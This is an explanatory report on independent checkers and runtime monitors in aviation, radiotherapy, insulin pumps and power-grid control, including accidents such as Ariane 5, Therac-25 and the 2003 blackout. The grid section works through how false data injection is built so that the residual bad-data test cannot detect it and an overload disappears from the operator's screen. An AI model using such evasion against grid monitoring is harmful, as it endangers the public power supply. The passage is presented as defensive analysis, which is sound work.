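The program converted a 64-bit floating-point number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion caused an error that the program did not handle.

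The developers had identified seven variables whose conversion could overflow and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because each check takes time and the computer was not supposed to use more than 80% of its capacity. Their analysis indicated that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4's trajectory, but the specification for the Ariane 5 unit did not include the new rocket's trajectory.

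A program verifier would not necessarily have prevented the Ariane 5 accident. If its precondition had been the range of velocities from Ariane 4, it could have correctly proved that the conversion never overflows. Without a limit on the velocity, it would have reported a possible overflow, and the engineers would have had to find out where the supposed limit came from. Only someone with the Ariane 5 trajectory could have checked whether the Ariane 4 range still applied.

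The rocket carried two inertial reference units, one of them a backup. They had identical hardware and software and received practically the same measurements. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later, so there was no working unit to switch to. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, call this a generic fault, a development fault copied into every redundant unit. Identical copies protect well against random hardware failures, which seldom occur in two units at once. The earlier argument for multiplying two channels' probabilities does not apply here, because it holds only if the second channel may be free of the fault.

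The system's response to the error made matters worse. Its specification required the processor to report a failure and shut down, which makes sense if the hardware has broken and a working backup is available. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned too far into the airstream and broke up.

The calculation was not needed at that point. It belonged to a routine that aligned the unit before lift-off and kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards, a feature that allowed Ariane 4 to resume an interrupted countdown quickly. If the program had replaced the excessive number with 32,767 and continued, the rocket would not have been lost in this way. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data instead of stopping.

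EASA's 2017 guidance lists arithmetic overflow among the foreseeable errors that designers should handle. For levels A and B, it recommends considering run-time protection, since static analysis alone may not be appropriate. EASA also asks developers to specify how the software handles each error. Ariane's developers had specified a response, which shows that the response needs as much scrutiny as the check.

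### The Simplex design

A backup that differs from the main system avoids Ariane's problem, and if it is also much simpler, engineers have a better chance of proving it correct. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex design. It has four parts:

1. A complex controller flies the aircraft in normal use. It may be efficient and comfortable, but nobody has to prove it safe.
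2. A simple backup controller can keep the aircraft within its safety limits, perhaps with a rougher or slower flight.
3. The recoverable region is the set of states, such as heights and speeds, from which the backup can still do this.
4. A switching rule hands control to the backup before the aircraft can leave that region.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated set of control laws and a secondary set based on those of the older 747.

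The rule is easiest to see in one dimension. An aircraft is h metres above flat ground and descending at v metres per second. The backup can accelerate it upwards at a = 40 m/s², which is roughly what remains of a 5 g pull after gravity. It stops the descent within v²/(2a) metres, so the recoverable region is

h ≥ v²/(2a).

At 200 m/s, the backup needs 200²/80 = 500 metres. But a monitor that waits until h is exactly 500 may be too late, because it checks only at intervals and the complex controller can steepen the dive in between. Let T be the interval and b the largest downward acceleration that the complex controller can command. In the worst case, the next check finds the aircraft descending at v + bT, and vT + bT²/2 metres lower. The monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if

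h − vT − bT²/2 ≥ (v + bT)²/(2a).

With T = 0.1 seconds and b = 10 m/s², the limit at 200 m/s is about 525 metres. At 530 metres the complex controller may continue for another tenth of a second. At 520 metres the monitor switches to the backup, which stops the descent with 20 metres to spare.

The safety argument is by induction. Suppose the aircraft is in the recoverable region at one check. If the rule leaves the complex controller in charge, the aircraft will still be in the region at the next check, whatever that controller does. If the rule switches to the backup controller, the backup takes over from a recoverable state and keeps the aircraft safe. The argument doesn't depend on the complex controller's code, so it holds even if a language model wrote that code.

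The trusted base is still large, as it includes the backup, the switch, the sensors, and the values of a and b. If ice on the wings reduces a to 30 m/s², the backup needs 667 metres, so switching at 525 metres is too late. The argument also does not show that the aircraft reaches its destination. A poor complex controller could trigger the switch every few minutes, and a rule for handing control back must not cause control to cycle between that controller and the backup.

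### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works on the same principle, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn or are concentrating on something else. Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

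The US Air Force introduced the system on its F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled it out, and the pilot recovered. By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots in real flights, though that count doesn't show how often the system fails to act.

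The developers designed the system as much to avoid false alarms as to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets, and a pilot who has to fight an unwanted pull-up will switch the system off, so the developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The pilot can also override a recovery.

In flight tests, pilots did not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began within roughly 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. In the simplified example above, an aircraft descending at 200 m/s covers 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system should act somewhere between 800 and 500 metres. Every allowance for errors in the map, the measured height or the predicted path has to fit in those 300 metres. The system also can't avoid an obstacle missing from its map.

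The standards organisation ASTM International has made the general approach a standard practice, F3269. It describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex function using a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Another component checks the data that reach the monitor. The complex function does not have to meet the usual level of assurance, because the safety argument depends on the other parts, which must meet it. The first edition, in 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems generally.

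F3269 provides a structure, but it cannot define the recoverable region for a particular aircraft. Defining that region is easier for ground collisions, where the danger is visible on a map and one manoeuvre usually helps, than for faults in fuel management or navigation.

### What regulators had said about AI by late 2026

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applied the logic of DO-178C to AI tools. It wrote that these tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on an output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

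If a language model writes a function, a proof that covers the function's output but not its timing does not "fully" verify it, so engineers would need other evidence for the rest. The paper presents EASA's approach for discussion and is not a rule.

Most of the regulators' work on AI concerns a different case, in which a trained model is part of the aircraft's equipment. SAE International, a standards organisation, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for such systems, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It explains that DO-178C does not suit them because engineers can trace ordinary source code to the function it serves but cannot do the same for the internal design of a trained model.

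The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. It therefore excludes level A flight controls. It also excludes a language model that writes C code on the ground, because the aircraft carries the code and not the model. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the groups then planned to publish in June 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

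EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI, from November 2025, likewise start with machine learning from data. They leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A newer draft of EASA's technical guidance, open for comment until August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). EASA also treats AI-based tools as a separate area of its work for 2024 to 2027, according to a presentation by its representative David Waller (*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

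The FAA has put less in writing about tools. In a presentation on its AI roadmap, the FAA (2024) listed the principles of using existing regulation as far as possible and treating AI as an engineering tool. Applicants still have to demonstrate compliance for the software, the system and the aircraft. Under those principles, code from a language model has to meet the same objectives as code from a person. The FAA's notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies to the agency's own employees and contractors, not to applicants.

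In November 2026, FAA head Bryan Bedford said that the agency was also exploring AI for certifying new kinds of aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). If an applicant and a regulator both used language models to review the same code, the models' mistakes might coincide, as happened in the earlier experiments.

Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes a software engineer working with Code Assistant, one of more than 70 generative AI applications at the company. ELISA is a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Its June workshop slides, *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), question whether an AI tool can be qualified when its results vary and nobody knows how many errors it will miss. They propose keeping a person in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

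That objection is strong when the AI tool is the checker or writes the tests. It is weaker when the tool only writes code, because the code stays the same once it is written and a qualified verifier can examine it. ELISA's examples also include having a model write requirements from existing code. This is riskier because models in the earlier experiments copied a program's mistakes into its specification.

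## Checkers in medical devices

Aircraft software passes most of its checks before the aircraft enters service, but in radiotherapy every patient needs a new treatment plan, so hospitals check each plan. Second calculations of the dose go back to the 1950s (*Monitor unit verification for Varian TrueBeam VMAT plans*).

### The second calculation of a radiation dose

A linear accelerator aims X-ray beams at a tumour from several directions. A doctor prescribes the dose, measured in gray (Gy), and outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan. The planning system then searches for beam shapes and intensities that treat the tumour and spare the organs, and calculates the dose in each part of the body.

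The second program repeats only the dose calculation. It takes the beams as given, so it cannot check whether a better plan exists or whether the doctor outlined the right tissue.

Accelerators measure their output in monitor units. Physicists typically calibrate the machine so that one unit delivers one centigray (cGy), a hundredth of a gray, at a reference point under fixed conditions. For a simple beam, the number of units is

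MU = D / (k × S × T × W).

D is the dose wanted at a point in the tumour, and k is the dose per monitor unit under reference conditions. S corrects for beam size, T for the tissue in front of the point, and W for a wedge, a piece of metal that weakens one side of the beam more than the other.

Suppose D is 100 cGy, k is 1, S is 1.02, T is 0.78 and W is 0.70. The formula gives 100 / (1.02 × 0.78 × 0.70), or about 180 units. If the planning system gives 184, the two differ by about 2%, and a physicist who allows a 5% difference accepts the plan. If someone left the wedge out of the plan, the planning system would give about 126 units, and the physicist would have to explain a 30% difference.

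A 2011 report by Stern and colleagues for Task Group 114 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) covers these simpler treatments. The report allows for some disagreement between the two calculations because the second often uses a simpler model of the patient. It suggests investigating differences above roughly 2% to 5%, depending on the treatment.

A tolerance also lets some errors through. If the planned dose is 7% too high and the checker's estimate is 2.5% too high, the two differ by only 4.4%, and the plan passes.

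In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), metal leaves shape the beam to vary its intensity, so a few correction factors no longer describe it. *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification* (Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, 2021) contains the AAPM's guidelines for these treatments. It cites a 2012 survey in which more than half of users compared the dose at a single point and only 6% compared it in three dimensions. A single-point check is a partial checker because the dose at the centre of the tumour can be right while the spinal cord receives too much.

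Newer programs recalculate the dose throughout the patient. Barnes (2025), in *A pathway away from measurement‐based patient‐specific QA*, reviews studies of four such programs and finds their results largely favourable. In one exception, the program RadCalc overestimated the dose in the corners of large beams because its own model left out a part of the accelerator that blocks radiation there.

### Recalculation compared with measurement

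Many hospitals also deliver each IMRT plan to a measuring device before treating the patient. Kry and colleagues (2019), in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement*, tested whether recalculation or measurement better predicts failure in an outside audit. The audit uses a phantom, a model of a head and neck with radiation detectors inside. Each hospital plans a treatment for the phantom and irradiates it, and an organisation called IROC compares the measured dose with the planned one.

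The researchers had 339 phantom results, along with the hospitals' own measurements of the same plans. They recalculated each plan with the program Mobius3D. At the usual clinical thresholds, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive as measurement in detecting the plans that failed. An earlier summary by Kry, *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, gives these figures for 337 of the cases:

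| Method | Failing plans detected | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own measurement | 6% | 0.60 |
| Independent recalculation | 72% | 0.79 |

The last column is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen failing plan as worse than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 0.5. Recalculation did better on this measure, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but it also raised more false alarms at the usual thresholds.

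Only 18 of the 337 phantoms failed, so the percentages represent 1 and 13 of those 18 plans. With so few failures, the true sensitivity of recalculation could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 90%. Recalculation missed five failing plans, and neither method was good at detecting modest errors.

Each method also has errors it cannot detect. Recalculation cannot reveal a leaf that sticks or a beam that is too strong, because it doesn't test the accelerator. Measurement tests the accelerator, but it uses a phantom instead of the patient. *Independent calculation of dose from a helical TomoTherapy unit* points out that measurement can therefore miss errors such as the wrong patient's CT scan or a wrong table of tissue densities.

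Kry and colleagues' checker was also more independent than many hospitals' checkers, because IROC prepared its own models of the beams. Hospitals often set up both programs from the same measurements. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* warns that an error in those measurements can enter both. If a physicist measures the wedge factor as 0.70 when it is really 0.73, both programs will agree on a number of units that is too high.

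Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021) disputes the broader claim that measuring devices cannot work. The company has a commercial interest because it sells these devices, but its position has some independent support. Barnes cites two studies in which measurement detected clinically relevant errors when the tolerances were suitable. In another study in the review, 17 centres measured plans with deliberate errors. Seven approved plans that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%, so in practice many hospitals' procedures were not strict enough.

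Barnes concludes that hospitals do not necessarily need to measure every plan if they recalculate the dose with a second program, test the accelerator thoroughly and check the transfer of data to it. Transfer needs its own check because the accelerator may receive a different plan from the one the second program checked. In one study that Barnes describes, 19.7% of 2,774 plans had at least one transfer failure, mostly in manual steps.

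The accelerator's log can help show that the machine received the right plan, but it is weaker evidence that the leaves moved correctly, because the machine being tested produces the log. In some newer treatments, staff make a new plan while the patient is lying on the treatment couch, so they cannot measure it before treatment and have little choice in how to check it.

In IROC's audits between 2013 and 2019, 22% of spine phantom irradiations and 15% of moving lung phantom irradiations failed, according to Edward, Glenn and colleagues in *Dose calculation errors as a component of failing IROC lung and spine*. Physicists also have to check more than dose. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* notes that the AAPM's guidance on reviewing a plan lists 135 items.

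### Plans generated by AI

A second dose calculation works the same way whether a person or a neural network designed the plan, but it doesn't detect when a plan correctly follows the wrong instructions. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists would detect such errors. They used a system that outlines the organs and plans the treatment automatically. The user enters only the prescription, the parts to treat, and the margin, which is extra tissue around each target to allow for movement and positioning errors.

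The researchers generated plans for 20 prostate patients and entered wrong instructions for five of them. Two plans had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, and four had a margin of 3 mm instead of the standard 4 to 6 mm (one had both errors). Five physicists reviewed the plans without seeing the form where the user had entered the instructions.

The physicists never flagged a correct prescription, and they caught most of the wrong ones. The paper gives a detection rate of 80%, but its counts for the two rounds, four of five physicists and then three of five, suggest about 70%. They did much worse on margins:

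| Physicists | Wrong margins found (of 4) | Correct margins flagged as wrong (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Two who did not check margins | 0 | 0 |
| Three who did | 4 each | 6, 11 and 14 |

People who checked the margins either measured them by hand or redrew them in their own planning software, which draws them slightly differently. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the affected targets did not help, nor did adding a reference outline.

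Because the system used the wrong margins, its plans met the dose goals for the targets it had drawn but not for the larger ones it should have drawn. For the prostate, the median dose that reached 98% of the correct target was 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. A second program would have confirmed the dose in these plans, because the calculation was right.

A program could compare the margin the user enters with the hospital's standard, which is far easier than measuring the finished outline. Court and colleagues are adding default margins for each hospital and a warning when someone changes them. Their study had few planted errors, and all five reviewers worked at one institution, but it tested whether reviewers notice errors, which approval rates do not measure.

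*Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker et al., 2026) describes 78 throat cancer patients treated at one hospital over 28 months. A neural network predicted a suitable dose for each patient, and conventional software then searched for proton beams that would produce it and calculated the resulting dose. The network's prediction was only a target, so the final dose figures did not depend on its accuracy.

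A planner spent about two hours adjusting each plan, using a separate statistical model that estimated achievable doses to healthy organs. A doctor, a planner and a physicist then reviewed the plan. For every fifth patient, a planner also made a complete plan by hand for comparison.

The reviewers accepted all 78 plans, including ten that narrowly missed a goal for covering the target. In the 16 comparisons, the adjusted AI plans gave less radiation to the salivary glands than the manual plans did, but two of the AI plans missed a goal, while all the manual plans met theirs. These results support the quality of the plans but provide little evidence about whether the reviewers would have caught a dangerous one, since van Bruggen and colleagues did not plant any errors.

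### Three radiotherapy accidents

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the US and Canada, several of whom died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent dangerous settings (Leveson and Turner, 1993). In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software for this protection.

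The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. The greatest danger was that the strong beam would fire without the target in place. One routine checked the position of this equipment only when a certain variable was not zero. The program added 1 to the variable on each pass, but the variable was one byte long, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. In January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed a button just as the variable returned to zero, and the patient received a fatal overdose.

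The Therac-20's software also had a different bug, which had caused the Therac-25 overdoses in Texas. On the Therac-20, the bug's only known effect was blown fuses, because the interlocks stopped the beam. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, with no apparent justification. AECL's later corrections to the Therac-25 included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

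Twenty-eight patients at Panama's National Oncology Institute received overdoses in 2000 and 2001 from a cobalt machine, whose dose depends on treatment time. The planning program accepted at most four shielding blocks per beam. Staff who needed a fifth found that they could enter several blocks as one outline. If they drew the outline in certain ways, the program calculated about twice the correct treatment time and gave no warning.

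Investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed at least five deaths to the radiation and found that the staff had not verified the computed times. A simple hand calculation would have caught the twofold error, which exceeds any reasonable tolerance. Unlike the Therac-25, the machine did what the staff set it to do, so a check of the machine alone would have found nothing wrong.

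In 2004, a hospital in Épinal, France, began treating prostate patients with dynamic wedges, which produce the effect of a metal wedge by moving part of the machine across the beam. Some staff misunderstood the planning software and calculated monitor units for metal wedges. Metal wedges absorb more radiation and so need more units, which meant the patients received too high a dose. If a metal wedge has a factor of 0.70 and the dynamic one 0.84, the 180 units in the earlier example deliver 120 cGy instead of 100.

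At least 23 patients received overdoses of 20% or more before the hospital stopped making the mistake in 2005. According to accounts of the official French inquiry, the hospital had a second calculation, but it did not work with dynamic wedges. The hospital had also stopped measuring the dose on patients during these treatments, so it introduced the new technique without either check.

The investigators also found about 400 other patients who had received roughly 8% too much radiation. The hospital took daily X-ray images to position these patients but did not count the dose from the images. A second calculation of the treatment beams would not have revealed this error, because the images were not part of the plan.

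### Limits on automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a program that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Limits on the dose work as runtime monitors. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, and only 60% of the calculated amount. Many systems also suspend insulin when glucose is low or predicted to be low soon.

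Suspension reduces the risk of low glucose but cannot remove insulin that is already in the body. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L and the lowest acceptable level is 3.9. At a level of 7 with two units still active, glucose is heading for 7 − 2 × 2.5 = 2, even if the pump stops immediately. The patient has to eat. Ignoring food and the liver's own glucose production, the system must keep

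G − 2.5 × I ≥ 3.9,

where G is the current glucose level and I is the active insulin in units. This is the same idea as the recoverable region in the Simplex design. At a level of 10 with one unit active, a monitor that enforces the rule would allow at most another 1.4 units.

In a 2013 trial, Bergenstal and colleagues tested pumps that could suspend insulin for up to two hours in 247 people prone to low glucose at night. Over three months, people using this feature had 32% fewer night-time episodes than those using the same pumps without it, and their average glucose control did not get worse. Later pumps act earlier. For example, Tandem's Basal-IQ suspends insulin if it predicts a glucose level below 4.4 mmol/L within 30 minutes.

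These monitors fail when the sensor is wrong, because they use the same sensor as the controller. Suppose the true glucose level is 5, the sensor reads 12, and the target is 6. The controller calculates a dose of (12 − 6) / 2.5 = 2.4 units, enough to cause a dangerous low. A limit of three units per dose would accept this, and so would the rule above, because it would also use the reading of 12. Low-glucose suspension would not start until the reading itself fell. A finger-prick test could reveal the error, but the system doesn't perform one.

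The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, sets accuracy requirements for sensors that control pumps. In the clinical study, a sensor may not read above 10 mmol/L when the true level is below 3.9, or below 3.9 when the true level is above 10. The error in the example does not break this rule, because the true level is 5. Other limits cover such errors, but they only restrict how often large errors happen.

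A sensor can also read too low, which makes the system withhold insulin the patient needs. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave false low readings and reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to them. Not all of these patients used automated pumps, but a pump using these readings would have given too little insulin, just as a person relying on them would.

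Other failures occur after the dosing decision. A pump counts the insulin it has pushed out, so if the tube leaks, the program overestimates the active insulin. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA reported 224 injuries, although every dose limit still held.

### Rules for generated code and software tools

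The main international standard for developing medical software is IEC 62304, which dates from 2006 and has an amendment from 2015. It divides software into three classes:

- Class A: a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of harm.
- Class B: a failure could lead to an injury that is not serious.
- Class C: a failure could lead to death or serious injury.

Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail when they assign its safety class, so a low failure estimate like AECL's 4 × 10⁻⁹ could not lower the class, but a safeguard outside the software can. Since 2015, this safeguard may be hardware, an independent software system or a medical procedure. A hospital's second dose calculation could count, but Épinal shows that a procedure can stop covering the treatment even if the software it protects against hasn't changed.

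The standard applies equally to generated code. If a language model wrote the dosing function for a class C insulin controller, the manufacturer would still need a detailed design for the function, tests against its requirements, and an analysis of how it could contribute to harm. A proof that the function never exceeds a dose limit could support part of that work, but it would not show that the limit suits the patient or that the sensor is accurate.

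The FDA recognises IEC 62304 but uses its own test for how much documentation a manufacturer must submit. Its 2023 guidance on device software requires more if a failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury before any safeguards are taken into account. An external dose limiter might therefore lower the controller's class under IEC 62304 without reducing the documentation the FDA requires.

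Medical device regulation has no equivalent of aviation's tool qualification levels. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems, with effort proportionate to the risk. The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalized in September 2025, takes a similar risk-based approach to production and quality-system software and accepts informal testing where a failure would not endanger safety.

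As in aviation, a tool needs more evidence if engineers rely on its output without verifying it by other means. But each manufacturer has to decide how much evidence is enough and justify that choice.

Much of the FDA's guidance on AI concerns trained models inside a device. Their behaviour can change with an update, as it might have at van Bruggen and colleagues' hospital, which changed its AI system's settings after 14 months to suit a new version of the planning software. A manufacturer can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes to such a model and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

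## Checkers in power-grid control

Grid operators depend on three calculations. A power-flow calculation predicts how much power each line will carry for a given pattern of generation and demand. State estimation works out the present condition of the grid from imperfect meter readings. Dispatch sets how much each power station produces to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any equipment.

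A checker can easily verify a power-flow solution by substituting it into the equations. It can test a dispatch against its limits in the same way, but needs something extra to test the cost. A state estimate is the hardest to check because the only evidence about the true state is often the readings that produced the estimate.

The exact equations for alternating current (AC) are nonlinear, so operators usually plan dispatch with a linear approximation called the DC model. It assumes constant voltages and ignores reactive power, the part of the power that supports voltage. In this model, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends.

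### A dispatch on three buses

A bus is a point where lines, power stations or customers connect. Suppose identical lines join three buses in a triangle, and each line can carry at most 80 MW. Station 1, at bus 1, produces power for $20 per MWh, and station 2, at bus 2, for $50. Customers at bus 3 need 150 MW. With suitable units, the flow from bus i to bus j is θᵢ − θⱼ, where θᵢ is the voltage angle at bus i.

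A solver proposes 90 MW from station 1 and 60 MW from station 2, with the angles θ₁ = 80, θ₂ = 70 and θ₃ = 0. The checker subtracts the angles to get flows of 80 MW from bus 1 to bus 3, 70 MW from 2 to 3, and 10 MW from 1 to 2. It then tests the balance at each bus:

- Bus 1 sends out 80 + 10 = 90 MW, which is what station 1 produces.
- Bus 2 sends out 70 − 10 = 60 MW, which is what station 2 produces.
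- Bus 3 receives 80 + 70 = 150 MW, which is what the customers need.

No flow exceeds 80 MW, so the dispatch is feasible. The angles serve as the witness. The table compares this dispatch with two others.

| Station 1, station 2 (MW) | Flows 1–3, 2–3, 1–2 (MW) | Cost per hour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 0 | 100, 50, 50 | $3,000 | reject |
| 90, 60 | 80, 70, 10 | $4,800 | accept |
| 60, 90 | 70, 80, −10 | $5,700 | accept |

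The checker accepts the last dispatch although it costs $900 an hour more than the one above it. It also doesn't test what happens after a failure. If the line from bus 1 to bus 3 shuts down, the line from bus 2 to bus 3 must carry all 150 MW, nearly twice its limit. Operators normally require the grid to survive the loss of any single element, a requirement known as N-1 security, so the checker has to repeat the test for each such loss.

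The equations describe only a steady state, so they cannot show whether the generators stay synchronized while the grid moves between steady states. The DC model also leaves out voltage. Holzer, Elbert and colleagues (2024), in *GO Competition Challenge 3*, explain that a dispatch from this model can break voltage limits, which automatic controls then have to correct. Running out of control capacity can damage equipment or cause a cascade of failures.

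### How far a dispatch is from the cheapest

A relaxation is an easier version of a problem with some constraints loosened or removed. Its lowest cost can't be higher than the original problem's, so it is a lower bound on that cost. Without line limits, station 1 could supply all 150 MW for $3,000. The $5,700 dispatch therefore costs at most $2,700 more than the cheapest feasible dispatch.

Keeping one line limit gives a better bound. If station 1 produces g₁, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 is (150 + g₁)/3, and the limit of 80 MW means that g₁ can be at most 90. The cost is

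20g₁ + 50(150 − g₁) = 7,500 − 30g₁,

which is then at least $4,800. This proves that the second dispatch in the table is optimal and that the third is $900 too expensive.

In the DC model, the multipliers of the dual program described earlier give such a bound. The AC problem is harder because a solver can stop at a dispatch that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022) describes relaxations that enclose all the allowed AC solutions in a larger, simpler set. If the best point in that set satisfies the original equations, it is the best solution overall. If the larger set is empty, the original problem has no solution.

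When a power-flow program does not converge, that is only weak evidence that the operating point is physically impossible. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) warns that the program has only failed to find an answer within its stopping rules. The operating point may still be possible, so a checker that treats non-convergence as a rejection can reject it wrongly.

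### The evaluator in the Grid Optimization Competition

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, has run three competitions for grid solvers. In the first, 27 teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it all on the same hardware and scored the outputs themselves. The 352 problems in the final event involved grids with 500 to 30,000 buses and thousands of possible failures.

Each team wrote two programs. The first had 10 or 45 minutes, depending on the category, to find a dispatch for normal operation. The second had two seconds per failure to compute the grid's state after each failure. Operators often don't need these post-failure states, but the organisers needed them to assess whether the dispatch was secure. The states serve as a witness, like the angles in the example.

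The evaluator checked some constraints strictly, but line overloads and imbalances between supply and demand only added penalties to the cost. *Computationally Efficient Solutions for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2020) describes a dispatch that sets every generator to the middle of its range, whatever the demand. The competition's rules counted this as a feasible solution, and its cost served as the worst case. A feasible dispatch was therefore not necessarily safe for an operator to use.

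The cost formula also averages the penalties over all possible failures. With 1,000 failures, a severe overload after one of them adds only a thousandth of its penalty to the cost. This is reasonable for ranking solvers, but an operator also needs to know the worst case.

The third competition added decisions about which generators to switch on and used the AC equations for normal operation, but Holzer and colleagues' model includes only real power for the state after a line failure, so it cannot compute voltages in that state. The organisers required reserves of reactive power instead.

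### Errors that the bad-data test cannot detect

State estimation starts with a list of meter readings, z. In the DC model,

z = Hx + e,

where x is the list of unknown angles, H is a matrix that converts angles into the expected readings, and e is the measurement error. In the triangle, θ₃ is 0, so x consists of θ₁ and θ₂. If meters measure the flows 1–3, 2–3 and 1–2, the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

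The estimator chooses the angles x̂ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings z and the expected readings Hx̂. The residual is the vector of these differences, r = z − Hx̂. The standard test for bad measurements rejects the readings if the length of r exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the true flows are 80, 70 and 10, but the first meter reads 95. No angles fit all three readings. The best fit gives flows of 90, 75 and 15, and the residual is (5, −5, −5), with a length of about 8.7. A test with a threshold of 5 would detect the fault.

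But the test can't detect an error of the form Hc, where c is any list of angles. The least-squares estimate is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. Adding Hc to the readings changes it to

x̂ + (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual is unchanged. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018) gives the same proof and points out that an attacker can choose c to move particular readings to a desired value.

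Suppose station 1 produces 135 MW and station 2 produces 15 MW. The true flows are 95, 55 and 40, so the line from bus 1 to bus 3 is overloaded. An attacker subtracts 20 from the first and third readings, which corresponds to c = (−20, 0). The readings become 75, 55 and 20. They fit the angles θ₁ = 75 and θ₂ = 55 exactly, so the test accepts them and the operator's screen no longer shows the overload.

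A trustworthy meter at station 1 would expose this attack because it would read 135 MW, whereas the false flows imply 75 + 20 = 95 MW. The attacker would have to change that reading too to avoid detection. Broken meters rarely produce errors that are consistent with each other by chance, so the test is still useful against ordinary faults.

Residual tests can still miss false data when they use the AC power-flow equations. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, construct false readings that obey these equations and show that the tests may fail to distinguish them from normal data. They recommend additional defences that do not rely on the consistency of the measurements.

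### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two computer failures that afternoon, one in a state estimator and one in an alarm program.

The estimator belonged to MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in the region. At about 12:15, the check correctly flagged that the estimator's solution differed too much from the readings, because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the estimator's automatic five-minute runs to look for the problem. The analyst had a good solution by 13:00 but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

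Staff noticed the problem at about 14:40, but MISO's estimator failed again because its model had the wrong status for a second line. The estimator and the program that tests the effects of possible failures were not fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

Meanwhile, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stalled shortly after 14:14. When its server failed at 14:41, the program moved, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the first server and confirmed that its processes were running, but the alarms were still not working, and the staff did not ask the control room about them.

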